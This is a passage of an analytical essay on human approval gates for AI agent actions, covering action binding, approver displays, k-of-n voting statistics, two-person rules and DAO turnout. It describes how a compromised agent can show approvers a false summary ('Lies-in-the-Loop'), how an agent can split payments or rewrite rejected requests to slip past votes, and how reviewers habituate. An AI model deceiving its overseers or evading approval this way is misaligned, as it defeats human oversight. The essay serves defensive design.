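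### Binding the approval to the exact action

Even with a good enforcement point, the payment that the bank executes might differ from the one that the validators approved. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, describe a system in which an agent proves that its request satisfies a policy without revealing the private data behind it. They point out that a valid proof, π, for the authorised request does not settle which request will run:

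VerifyAuth(q_auth, π) = 1 ⇏ q_exec = q_auth

Here q_auth is the authorised request, q_exec is the executed one, and ⇏ means "does not imply". The agent generates the proof before it acts, so the proof cannot constrain what happens afterwards. Ensuring that the executed request matches the authorised one requires something trustworthy at the moment of execution.

The enforcement point can hash the payment instruction just before sending it and compare the result with the hash that the validators signed. Both sides must write the instruction in the same form, because "$250,000" and "250000.00" have different hashes. The approval also needs an expiry time and a number that works only once (a "nonce"). Otherwise, the agent could present the same three signatures twice and pay the supplier $500,000.

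*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from three deployed agent products. In 12 of them, an approval did not cover what the agent's action actually did. In the other five, an approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed.

A matching hash does not always solve the second problem. Suppose the validators approve the instruction "pay supplier 4471 $250,000", and somebody then changes the bank account in the record for supplier 4471. The instruction's hash still matches, but the money goes elsewhere. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this "stale consent". The same thing can happen when an email address stands for a list of people, or when a command to delete all matching records runs after new records have arrived. The proposed remedy is to do a dry run of a risky action first and ask people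 to approve its effect instead of the command.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) likewise treats an approval as a signed right that works once, and only while the relevant system state stays the same. A change to the target, the amount or the context cancels it. The system also marks the right as used before the first step that has any effect, so two simultaneous attempts cannot both succeed.

Strict binding also lets harmless changes cancel an approval. If the approval for the $250,000 payment depended on the exact balance of the paying account, every small purchase would send the payment back to the validators for another vote. Software can vote again in milliseconds, but a finance director would soon tire of repeated requests. It seems sensible to bind the approval only to facts that could change the decision, such as the supplier's account number.

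Binding each approval to one action also doesn't prevent harm that builds up over several actions. The agent could pay the supplier in four instalments of $62,500, each too small to need a vote. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with cases like this, where each step is allowed but the steps together produce a result the user had forbidden. Its "Cumulative Consent Ledger" tracks the results of earlier actions and shows the reviewer what the next one would complete. The paper's monitor sharply reduced the number of unsafe effects when used as a gate. For payments, a simpler version would be to require a vote once the total paid to a supplier in a month passes the limit.

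### What the approvers see

The bank may execute exactly what the validators signed, and the result can still be a disaster if they signed something other than what they thought. This happened to Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025.

Bybit kept a large amount of ether, the currency of Ethereum, in a wallet that needed several people's signatures for each transfer. NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* puts the minimum at three. The signers reviewed what looked like a routine transfer within the company, but attackers had altered what the signers' screens showed. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, said all the signers saw the correct address, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*. They approved the transfer, and the attackers took about 400,000 ether.

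The US government attributed the theft to North Korea within a week. The FBI's public notice, *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), put the loss at about $1.5 billion. Al-Monitor's *North Korea behind $1.5 billion crypto theft, FBI says* (2025) reports that the FBI blamed a group known as Lazarus.

The stolen money was on a ledger, where enforcement is easiest. The transaction had enough genuine signatures, so the ledger executed what the signers had actually signed. It could not undo the transfer. The thieves quickly spread the money over thousands of addresses, and the FBI had to ask exchanges and other companies to block transactions from those addresses.

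Requiring several signatures gave little protection against this common-cause error. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker controls what a given screen shows. If three signers use independently secured systems, the chance that all three see a false description is 0.01³, or one in a million. If all the signers depend on the same system, the chance is 1%, however many signers there are.

The signers could also have checked the transfer on the hardware device that held the key, but according to an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, they approved it without verifying the full details there. An independent display is not much use if approvers can skip it. It would be safer to require each approver to confirm the amount and destination on the display before the device will sign.

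An AI agent that summarizes its own actions can supply the false description itself. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) discusses an attack called "Lies-in-the-Loop", in which a compromised coding agent shows the user a harmless summary and then runs something else. Security researchers reported the attack to the vendors, who classed it as outside the threats they were defending against.

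Weng proposes a standard called "consent integrity", with four conditions. A trusted program outside the agent must produce the description from the real action. The description must include the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go or whether the action permanently destroys anything. It must reach the approver through a channel that the agent cannot alter or use to approve its own action. The approval must cover only that exact action, which Weng's prototype ensures with a hash. Makers of hardware wallets and banking devices have long followed similar principles, but a bank transfer is easier to describe than a computer command, which may be in code that hides its purpose.

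The prototype produces the descriptions and checks the hashes, but Weng assumes that the trusted channel exists and that every action passes through the program. Weng tested the prototype on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary software. It flagged 90% of them, though it marked most of these as "uninspectable" without identifying the danger. Many of the 133 it did not flag look minor, since 85 only wrote files to places such as temporary folders, but Weng counts 21 as real gaps in the analysis.

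The cautious prototype marked 87% of 28,798 normal commands as uninspectable, mostly because the software involved was not on its list of trusted tools. A longer list would produce fewer warnings but let more misuse through. Weng concludes that a program which only examines commands as they leave the agent cannot avoid this trade-off.

This kind of gate suits a payment much better. A payment has an amount, a date and two accounts, and trusted code can display all of them. Trusted code can also display the details of a request to give someone access to a folder. Voters will find it far harder to judge whether to run a thousand lines of new code, however securely the code reaches them.

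*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a web browser. Just before the agent submits a form, trusted code reads the real recipient, amount and destination from it. The browser shows these on a card in its own interface, where the web page cannot change them, with "Deny" as the default. When the request leaves the browser, the code compares the recipient and amount with the approved values and stops the request if either has changed.

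Tests of the card covered several AI models, 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. Without any gate, 78% of the attacks succeeded. An ordinary confirmation box, which took its wording from the web page, reduced this only to 72%. With the card, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 80% without a gate. Asking for approval achieved very little on its own, so nearly all of the protection came from what the approver saw and from the final comparison.

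However, the approver in these tests was a program that rejected every action the card marked as high-risk. The result shows that the card contained enough information for a perfectly diligent person to stop the attacks. Irshad and colleagues leave it to future research to measure how many attacks real people would stop.

The rule for marking risk would also suit the purchasing agent poorly. It flags any outside recipient that the user did not name in the original instruction, which works well for "pay Alice $20". But this agent's job includes finding new suppliers, so the card would mark each one as high-risk, and validators who see the same warning on every order may stop reading it.

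## Approval by human voters

Even an enforcement point that works perfectly will send a bad payment if the voters approve it. How often they approve bad payments depends on who they are, how many of them must agree, and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Who can vote

The purchasing gate relies on named signers under a k-of-n rule. Suppose a procurement manager replaces the fraud-screening program, so that all five validators are people or institutions that decide through people. The organisation can choose them for what they know. The bank can see who owns the receiving account, for example, and the auditor has probably handled many false invoices. If each of the five spends half an hour on the payment, at $100 an hour, the decision costs $250, or 0.1% of the payment. But whoever appoints the signers has a good deal of influence over how they vote.

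A randomly drawn jury removes most of that influence. Its members come from a larger pool, such as an organisation's employees or a country's adults, and nobody can tell in advance whom to lobby. Twelve jurors working three hours each at $25 an hour cost $900, plus the cost of running an honest draw. Most of them would know little about invoices and would need a briefing, and an error in it would reach all twelve. A jury seems better suited to questions of fairness, such as whether an agent should decide the order of a hospital's waiting list.

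Giving one vote to each verified person has the strongest claim to be democratic, but it takes a lot of work. The organisation must check that every voter is a real member and votes only once, which signatures alone do not prove. If 10,000 members each spent ten minutes reviewing the supplier, they would use almost 1,700 hours. At $25 an hour, that is about $42,000, a sixth of the payment. In practice members are unpaid, and many choose not to spend the time. Some voters may be excellent accountants, but their votes count no more than anyone else's.

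According to *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025), the most common voting scheme in DAOs is a yes-or-no choice with one vote per token. Anyone who buys a token can take part, so the DAO does not have to check identities. Voting directly on the ledger often incurs high transaction fees. A DAO can avoid them by voting on a separate platform, such as Snapshot, and recording only the final result on the ledger. Balietti and colleagues warn that the DAO might then fail to honour the vote, or that members might hold parallel votes on different platforms. An enforcement point that verifies each signature itself could not accept the recorded result alone.

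Holding a token gives a person a financial stake but is little evidence of expertise. Token holders have good reason to stop a payment that would drain the treasury, but much less reason to stop an action that harms outsiders. Large holders can also outvote everyone else.

Some DAOs weight votes differently to limit this. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues, 2026) describes square-root voting, where a holder's power grows with the square root of their tokens. Somebody with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes. But if that person spread the tokens over 100 wallets, each wallet would hold 100 tokens and have 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. Square-root voting therefore needs identity checks, which token voting was meant to avoid.

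Ballandies and colleagues also list methods that change the timing of approval. Under conviction voting, support for a proposal gains weight the longer a voter maintains it, and the proposal passes once its weighted support reaches a threshold. This might suit an annual budget but be too slow for an invoice due within days. Under optimistic governance, a proposal passes unless it is vetoed within a set period, which saves effort but risks nobody looking closely at a doubtful proposal.

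In many DAOs, token holders can also delegate their votes to another address, which may belong to someone else. This reduces the total time spent on each decision and can bring in more expertise, for example if members choose an accountant to vote on payments. It also reduces the number of separate judgements. If 1,000 members delegate to five people, the gate has the reliability of five voters, however many tokens' votes they cast.

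None of these forms necessarily gives a vote to the people an AI system affects. *AI Has No Rights* (Hodel and Kotut, 2025) starts from the ideal that AI systems should affect only people who have explicitly approved them. The operator would publish a statement of the system's purpose, data, risks and benefits. It would then seek approval from those affected, including people who never use the system, and pay them for the effort of understanding it. The system's "approval score" would be the share of affected people who approve.

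In one example, a teacher wants to use a language model to write quizzes and grade essays. The school's administrators and the students, represented by their parents, would decide whether to approve this use, perhaps for one school year and on certain conditions. If the teacher's statement turned out to be false, the teacher would stop using the model. Anyone who was affected without having approved the use, or in a way the approval did not cover, could file a complaint.

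Hodel and Kotut concede that their ideal is infeasible in practice. Asking everyone affected may work in a classroom, but a general-purpose chatbot affects too many people. As with ETHOS, the people affected would vote on a system and its uses, not on single actions. For the purchasing agent, the complaint mechanism is probably the more useful part of the proposal, because it could reveal harms to suppliers or employees that none of the five signers would notice.

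### How often k-of-n approval goes wrong

A gate can make two mistakes: it can pass a harmful action or block a harmless one. Suppose that the payment is fraudulent and that each voter has a 20% chance of missing this and approving. If the voters err independently, the chance that at least k of n approve is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, j) × m^j × (1 − m)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n

where m is each voter's chance of missing the harm and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j voters out of n. For the 3-of-5 rule, there are ten ways for exactly three voters to miss it, which gives 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.12%. Exactly four miss it 0.64% of the time, and all five 0.03% of the time. The fraudulent payment therefore passes with a probability of 5.8%. If the rule required all five to approve, only the last case would count, and the probability would be 0.03%.

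Unanimity is far better than a 3-of-5 rule at stopping harmful actions, but it also blocks many more harmless ones, such as legitimate payments. Suppose each voter independently rejects a harmless action 10% of the time. The 3-of-5 rule blocks the action only if at least three voters reject it, which happens 0.9% of the time. Unanimity blocks it if even one voter does, which happens 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of the time.

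These figures assume that each voter's mistakes have nothing to do with the others'. Now add a common-cause error. With probability c, a false summary misleads all five and they all approve. Otherwise they vote independently as before:

P(pass with shared error) = c + (1 − c) × P(pass)

If c is 10%, the fraudulent payment passes about 15% of the time under the 3-of-5 rule and 10% of the time under unanimity. The table gives results for every threshold.

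| Approvals required out of five | Harmful action passes, independent errors | Harmful action passes, 10% chance of shared error | Harmless action blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 71% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 26% | 34% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 15% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 11% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% | 41% |

Part of the increase occurs because the shared error raises each voter's overall chance of missing the fraud from 20% to 28%. But the shared error would let more frauds through even if each voter still missed only 20% overall. If half of those misses came from the shared error, the 3-of-5 rule would pass 11% of frauds, almost double the rate for independent voters who also miss 20%.

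The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that one large payment in 100 is fraudulent and would cost $250,000 if approved, while wrongly blocking a legitimate payment costs $1,000 in delay. With independent errors, the expected loss per 100 payments is about $15,300 if three of the five voters must approve, $9,700 if four must and $40,600 if all five must. With the shared error, the four-vote rule still has the lowest expected loss, at about $34,600, but its advantage over the three-vote rule shrinks to about $4,300.

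Unanimity might be worth all its false alarms for an action that could do large-scale, irreversible harm. But it wouldn't reduce the 10% chance that the same summary misleads everyone, which accounts for nearly all the remaining risk in this example. Improving the voters' information would therefore help much more than adding a sixth voter.

### Condorcet's theorem and shared evidence

The hope that a larger group will make fewer mistakes has a mathematical basis in a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the theorem for a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If all voters have the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right increases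 with the size of the group (for odd numbers of voters) and approaches certainty.

The 3-of-5 rule is a majority vote, so the theorem applies to it if the assumptions hold. If voters are independent and each catches 80% of frauds, a majority vote passes 5.8% of frauds with five voters, 2.0% with nine and 0.1% with 21. With the 10% shared error, these rates rise to 15%, 12% and 10%, and adding more voters cannot bring the rate below 10%.

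A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other's votes, but it does not make their mistakes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists influences that voters commonly share, including evidence, concepts, methods and a noisy or overheated room. When one voter gets the answer wrong, it is more likely that something misleading has affected the others too.

Condorcet's assumption requires the truth itself, such as a defendant's guilt, to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that in courtrooms and many expert panels, the latest common cause is instead a body of evidence that all the voters share. The five signers are in the same position. They see the same invoice, register entry and summary, but do not observe whether the supplier is genuine. If the invoice is forged,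 five careful readings of it reveal little more about the supplier than one would.

One possible repair is to assume independence only among voters who face the same evidence. For a particular forged invoice, whether the auditor spots it may well be independent of whether the insurer does. But the theorem then requires each voter to be right more than half the time on every kind of evidence that might come up, including the most misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence, and says the two assumptions are almost never justified together.

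Adding voters makes an approval gate less reliable when most of them are likely to be wrong. Suppose a forged payment request fools each voter 60% of the time. A majority vote among five people then approves it 68% of the time, and a vote among nine approves it 73% of the time. Fraudsters look for such cases. An agent could also reach them without planning to deceive anyone, by rewriting rejected requests until one passed.

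Condorcet's result is still useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the claim that huge groups become infallible but considers it more plausible that larger groups are more reliable. Other jury theorems support the second claim on weaker assumptions. But a gate's designer should count sources of evidence as well as voters.

Suppose the bank looks up the owner of the receiving account in its own records, and the auditor telephones the supplier on a number from a public register. The false summary now misleads only the other three voters. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the fraud still passes 15% of the time, because those three votes are enough to approve the payment. If four must approve, at least one of the two independent checkers also has to miss the fraud, and the rate falls from 11% to 4.2%. If all five must approve, it falls from 10% to 0.4%.

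The voting rule therefore has to ensure that the independent evidence can affect the outcome. He and Yu's framework did something similar by requiring approvals from at least three classes of evaluator. The purchasing organisation could do it more simply by giving the bank a veto over any payment to an account whose owner's name doesn't match the supplier's.

Discussion can make the voters better informed, for example if the auditor tells the others about the failed telephone call. But it can also let a confident finance director persuade four people who had doubts. It seems sensible to have each voter record a judgement before the discussion, so that the others can see any early objections.

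### Two-person rules

The European Union's AI Act requires a small human vote of this kind for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a street camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended up to July 2026.

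The rule does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the date for this category of high-risk systems. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed it from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by the new date will have to comply only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030.

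The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the settings where a false match could do the most damage, so the rule may protect people less than its wording suggests.

Article 14(5) is a precedent for requiring more than one person to approve the use of an AI system's output, but only within this scope. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires effective human oversight without specifying how many people must approve a decision. The two-person rule does not require a ledger or reviewers from different organisations. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or leave the deployer to implement them, so the check might be a software lock or an office procedure.

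Separate verification should stop one reviewer from copying the other. If each would wrongly confirm a false match 20% of the time, two independent reviewers would both do so 4% of the time. But both may be comparing the same blurred image with the same photograph of a lookalike, and a second reviewer can't remove that shared source of error. A travel record or an alibi would be better evidence than a second opinion on the photograph.

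Nuclear forces have much stricter two-person rules. The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires at least two people wherever somebody working alone could tamper with a weapon or a critical component. Each must be certified by a personnel reliability programme, have the relevant training, be able to detect a mistake or an unauthorised step promptly, and act at once to stop it. Two people with only interim certificates cannot form a team.

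The Air Force's rule requires the second person to watch the work as it happens and to understand it well enough to notice when it goes wrong. Many people who approve AI actions would not meet this standard. A manager who approves a thousand lines of code without being able to read them would count as a second person under a k-of-n rule, but not under the Air Force's.

Some of the enforcement is physical. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes launch keys in missile silos, placed too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed. In certain maintenance work, the Air Force secures a door with two combination locks and forbids any team member to know both combinations. These arrangements serve the same purpose as keeping the bank credential away from the purchasing agent. The rules let staff depart from the two-person requirement in an emergency that immediately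 threatens people or the security of a weapon, but staff must report it. A gate for AI actions would probably need a similar exception, for instance to shut down a server during an attack.

The two-person requirement does not apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US President alone can order a launch. The President may seek advice but needs no one's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers can question whether an order is legal, but this is more likely to lead to consultation and changes to the order than to a refusal. One reason for this arrangement is that a President responding to an incoming attack might have less than ten minutes to decide.

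Nuclear two-person rules are therefore a precedent for preventing unauthorised or incorrect acts, but a poor one for having a group judge whether an authorised act is wise. Under a similar rule, two clerks would confirm that the chief executive ordered the $250,000 payment and that the account number was right, but they would not decide whether the organisation should buy from this supplier.

### Botto's weekly vote

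Botto, an AI art project based on an idea by the German artist Mario Klingemann, generates images, and a DAO's community votes each week on which one to sell. It sold its first work in October 2021 for about $325,000, according to Fortune (2023). Weiss (2026), reporting on the troubled record of DAOs, says Botto has made millions from its art.

Before anyone votes, Botto generates tens of thousands of prompts and images a week, reduces them to 350 without human editing, and adds these to a pool of images left over from earlier rounds. As Botto's *Voting Points (VP)* explains, the website shows a voter two images at a time and asks which one they prefer, with the option to skip. Images that voters often choose appear more frequently, but one in five displays goes to a low-scoring image to keep some variety.

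Voters express their support in points. Anyone who locks up ("stakes") Botto's tokens for a whole round gets one point per token, while anyone who logs in gets 100 points for free. A holder with 10,000 staked tokens has as many points as 100 visitors without tokens. Unused points expire at the end of the week. If a holder withdraws their tokens before then, the system cancels their votes, which makes it harder to vote repeatedly with the same tokens from different accounts.

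Under the rule in Botto's *Leaderboard*, the image with the most points at the end of the round wins. Botto turns it into an NFT, a unique token on the ledger that represents ownership of the work, and auctions it. It then removes the 349 images with the fewest points, leaving 1,050 in the pool. The community receives 40% of the auction proceeds, according to Botto's *Project Summary*. Every thirteenth week there is no vote, and Botto chooses the work itself.

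Solo Contemporary's *Botto*, a gallery's page about the project, puts the community at more than 5,000 stakeholders. That figure counts members, and the number who vote in a given week could be much lower. Even if 5,000 people voted, their judgements would not be independent, because the leaderboard is visible throughout the round. A voter can see which image is ahead and add points to it, or abandon a favourite that has no chance.

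The voters may not be answering the same question. Klingemann told Fortune (2025) that they might be torn between choosing what they like and choosing what they think will sell. Condorcet's theorem would apply to predicting the sale price, which has a correct answer, but it probably doesn't apply to taste. Botto's sales are therefore weak evidence that a vote can identify harmful actions, though the project shows that a community can keep a routine vote going for years.

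Botto also differs from an approval gate because its voters choose which image to sell, not whether to sell one. They can skip a pair they dislike, but some image always wins. In the purchasing example, the five signers would have to choose which of 350 suppliers to pay and could not refuse them all. A bad choice does little harm in Botto's case, since the worst likely result is a dull picture that nobody buys.

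The step most relevant to AI agents comes before the vote, when a "taste" model selects the 350 images. *Botto DAO One Year Anniversary Event* quotes Klingemann explaining that the model learns from past votes to predict which new images will be popular, then mixes these with others that look different from anything the voters have seen. He added the unfamiliar images so that Botto would not become too repetitive or make only what voters already like.

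The art system is meant to learn what voters like, but the same feedback could be dangerous for a purchasing agent. If its developer trained the agent on which requests the signers approved, it would learn to produce requests that get approved, and some of the easiest ways might be to leave out awkward facts or split a large payment into small ones. As a rough equivalent of Klingemann's remedy of adding unfamiliar images, the organisation could have somebody other than the agent select some payments for review, including ones the agent had classified as routine.

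## Delay, workload and turnout

An approval gate takes voters' time and delays the agent. The agent may have to wait for votes to come in, for a fixed period after the vote, and for the result to reach finality on the ledger.

### Finality, voting and waiting

How long a transaction takes to become final depends on the ledger. Bitcoin users conventionally wait for six blocks before treating a transaction as final. Coin Center's *How long does it take for a bitcoin transaction to be confirmed* gives the common answer of one hour, based on an average of about ten minutes per block, but notes that blocks arrive at random. At that average, six blocks would take more than 90 minutes about 12% of the time.

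Ethereum normally takes 13 to 19 minutes to finalise a block, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Fast Confirmation Rule*. The rule gives a weaker assurance after about 13 seconds, which holds only if messages between honest participants arrive within eight seconds and honest participants control at least 75% of the currency locked up to secure the network. Some public ledgers are much faster. The Solana Foundation's *Alpenglow* (2026) describes a consensus protocol that went live on Solana on 21 October 2026. Its target for finality is about 150 milliseconds, down from 12.8 seconds.

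These differences matter if the agent has to wait for the ledger before every step. At 13 minutes each, 2,000 tool calls in a row would take 18 days on Ethereum, compared with five minutes at Solana's target. For a single $250,000 payment, an hour's wait on Bitcoin would probably be fine.

Gathering votes from a large group takes far longer. Arbitrum is a network built on top of Ethereum, and its DAO controls both the network's software and a treasury. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* recommends a week of discussion and then a week-long informal poll. The formal proposal follows, with three days' notice and 14 days of voting, or up to 16 if it reaches its quorum late. A payment from the treasury then waits another three days, so it takes at least 27 days from the start of the informal poll. A change to the network's software takes at least 42.

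The process is quicker at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange governed by its token holders. Its documentation lists a two-day delay, a seven-day vote and a two-day wait before execution, for a total of 11 days.

Ethereum's 19 minutes to finality is about one two-thousandth of Arbitrum's 27 days, so a faster ledger would barely speed up a DAO. It would help more with a panel of five named signers who answer within minutes.

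Arbitrum's constitution includes a waiting period after a vote so that users who object to the decision have time to withdraw their money before it takes effect. People affected by an AI agent's action often have no such exit, so a delay helps them only if somebody can still stop the action.

### Five hundred hours a day

If each of the five validators needs three minutes to review a request, voting on all 2,000 of the agent's daily tool calls would take 2,000 × 5 × 3 = 30,000 minutes, or 500 person-hours a day. Each validator would have to work 100 hours a day. The organisation could instead hire 63 full-time reviewers and share out the votes, which would cost $50,000 a day at $100 an hour.

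If only 40 consequential calls go to a vote, the total falls to 10 person-hours a day (two per validator) and the cost falls to $1,000. Three minutes per validator is not much time for a consequential decision. Giving the $250,000 payment half an hour per validator would add 2.25 person-hours that day.

Two hours a day from each validator is exactly enough for 40 requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way forward when someone denies a request. If the validators refuse 20% of requests, and the agent responds to each refusal with a new version that they are just as likely to refuse, the original 40 requests become 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50.

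If λ requests arrive each day and the validators can review μ, with λ greater than μ, the backlog after t days is

backlog = (λ − μ) × t

If 50 requests arrive each day and the validators review 40, the backlog grows by 10 a day. After 100 working days, 1,000 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 25 days for its turn. The backlog keeps growing unless the agent submits requests more slowly or the validators review them faster.

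Delays become serious even before that point, because requests arrive unevenly and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest queueing model, where both vary at random, the average time from request to decision is 1 ÷ (μ − λ) days. With a capacity (μ) of 40 requests a day, this is a tenth of a day when an average of 30 requests arrive daily (λ), one day at 39, and ten days at 39.9. A gate therefore needs spare reviewing capacity, even though it may seem wasteful on quiet days.

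Human capacity is also hard to expand. An operator can double the number of agents in an afternoon, but finding and training a second panel of auditors might take months. Automatic checks avoid the queue (the prototype by Jan and colleagues took under two seconds per decision), but they remove the human judgement that voting was meant to provide.

### When approval becomes a habit

People who face a long queue often clear it by checking less. Much of the evidence comes from software developers who use coding agents. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

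The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped checking, since most of the commands were probably safe. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

To measure attention more directly, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

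The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same throughout the session.

A k-of-n gate would perform very badly at these miss rates. If each of five voters independently misses a dangerous action 86.4% of the time, a 3-of-5 rule approves it 98% of the time. That is worse than the 86% for a single voter, as Condorcet's theorem predicts when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Requiring all five to approve would still let 48% of dangerous actions through, or 77% if each voter's miss rate were 95%.

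*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. They also took 3.5 times as long to respond, probably because the requests were waiting in a queue. Improvements in the agents could explain some of the extra approvals, but the increase followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period.

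In interviews with 12 users of AI, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that they could describe lapses in their own oversight but might not recognise one as it occurred. A validator who promises to be careful may therefore approve everything while sincerely believing they are keeping that promise.

Poor prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

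*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found considerably more alert reviewers. Participants whom the system asked each time stopped 60% of the actions that went beyond what a task required. The test included seven such actions, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command among many harmless ones. People may be better at catching problems that come up often.

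If that is right, an organisation could keep its validators alert by adding test requests that they should refuse, such as a payment to an invented supplier. It could also use the tests to measure each validator's miss rate, which it needs to choose a threshold. However, the tests would take up time, and the organisation would have to ensure that the enforcement point never executed one.

### Who bothers to vote

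Named signers can at least be paid to read requests. Members of a large DAO usually vote in their own time, and each one bears the full cost of studying a proposal while everybody shares the benefit. A member who cares only about money gains from studying it if

p × b > c

where p is the chance that this member's study changes the result, b is the member's own share of the benefit, and c is the cost of the study.

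Suppose 10,000 members own equal shares of a treasury, and there is a 1% chance that the $250,000 payment is fraudulent. The expected loss is $2,500, or 25 cents per member. Ten minutes of study at $25 an hour costs about $4. Even a member certain to decide the outcome would lose money by studying the payment. Yet having 20 members study it carefully would cost only $83 in total and could save the group far more.

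The members face a coordination problem because they all want 20 people to do the reviewing, but each would prefer not to be one of them. The obvious solution is to appoint and pay 20 reviewers, although this turns a mass vote back into a panel. Paying people for each vote works less well because they can collect the money without reading anything.

*Comparing Quorum Requirements across DAOs*, a report posted on Arbitrum's forum, gives quorums and turnout for several large DAOs, with token prices from December 2025. The last column below shows the votes cast as a share of all tokens in existence.

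| DAO | Quorum (tokens) | Votes cast, last five proposals | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum, rules and software | 217 million | 213–263 million | 2.1–2.6% |
| Arbitrum, spending and other matters | 145 million | 168–225 million | 1.7–2.3% |
| Uniswap | 40 million | 23–52 million | 2.3–5.2% |
| Lido | 50 million | 51–55 million | 5.1–5.5% |
| Optimism | 25.6 million | 46–62 million | 0.9–1.2% |
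| ENS | 1 million | 1.3–1.6 million | 1.3–1.6% |

One of Uniswap's five proposals missed its quorum, as had several earlier Lido proposals. For comparison, holders of about 2.7 billion of Tesla's 3.2 billion shares took part in a recent shareholder vote.

The percentages understate how active DAO members are, because many tokens are not in circulation, and in several of these DAOs owners cannot vote until they register their tokens by delegating them to themselves or someone else. According to a reply in the forum thread *[Constitutional] DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO*, more than 70% of Arbitrum's delegated tokens were active at times in 2025, and over 10,000 wallets had voted at least once in the past year.

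High turnout shows that a gate can reach decisions, but none of these figures measures how carefully voters studied what they were voting on. Clicking "for" takes a few seconds, and one delegate with a million tokens counts as a million tokens of turnout.

### When the quorum is missed

An approval gate needs a default for when too few people vote. At Arbitrum and Uniswap, a proposal that misses its quorum fails. With a veto window, the action goes ahead unless it is vetoed, so not voting in effect approves it.

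A vote that requires a quorum can block every proposal if turnout is too low. Arbitrum used to set its quorum as a percentage of all the tokens that could in principle vote. The number of these tokens kept growing as new ones came into circulation, while the number registered for voting barely changed. According to a 2025 proposal on the voting site Goverland, participation had fallen from 8% of votable tokens in early 2024 to 4–5%. The DAO lowered the requirement for major changes from 5% to 4.5%, but this didn't solve the problem. In October 2025 a pseudonymous user, chvax.eth, in *[ARBITRUM] [Constitutional] AIP*, posted a proposal warning that the quorum would soon exceed the active voting power and bring the DAO "to a standstill".

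The proposed solution was to tie the quorum to the tokens that people had actually registered. Tally's *[Constitutional] DVP Quorum & Proposal Cancellation* (2026) gives the formula:

quorum = min{maximum, max{α × DVP, baseline}}

Here DVP is the delegated voting power. For major changes, α is 0.5, the baseline is 150 million tokens and the maximum is 450 million. With 349 million tokens delegated, the quorum falls to about 174 million. The proposal passed and took effect, but the formal vote came more than four months after the informal poll and had to meet the old quorum. If turnout had fallen a little further before the vote, the members might have been unable to pass the proposal.

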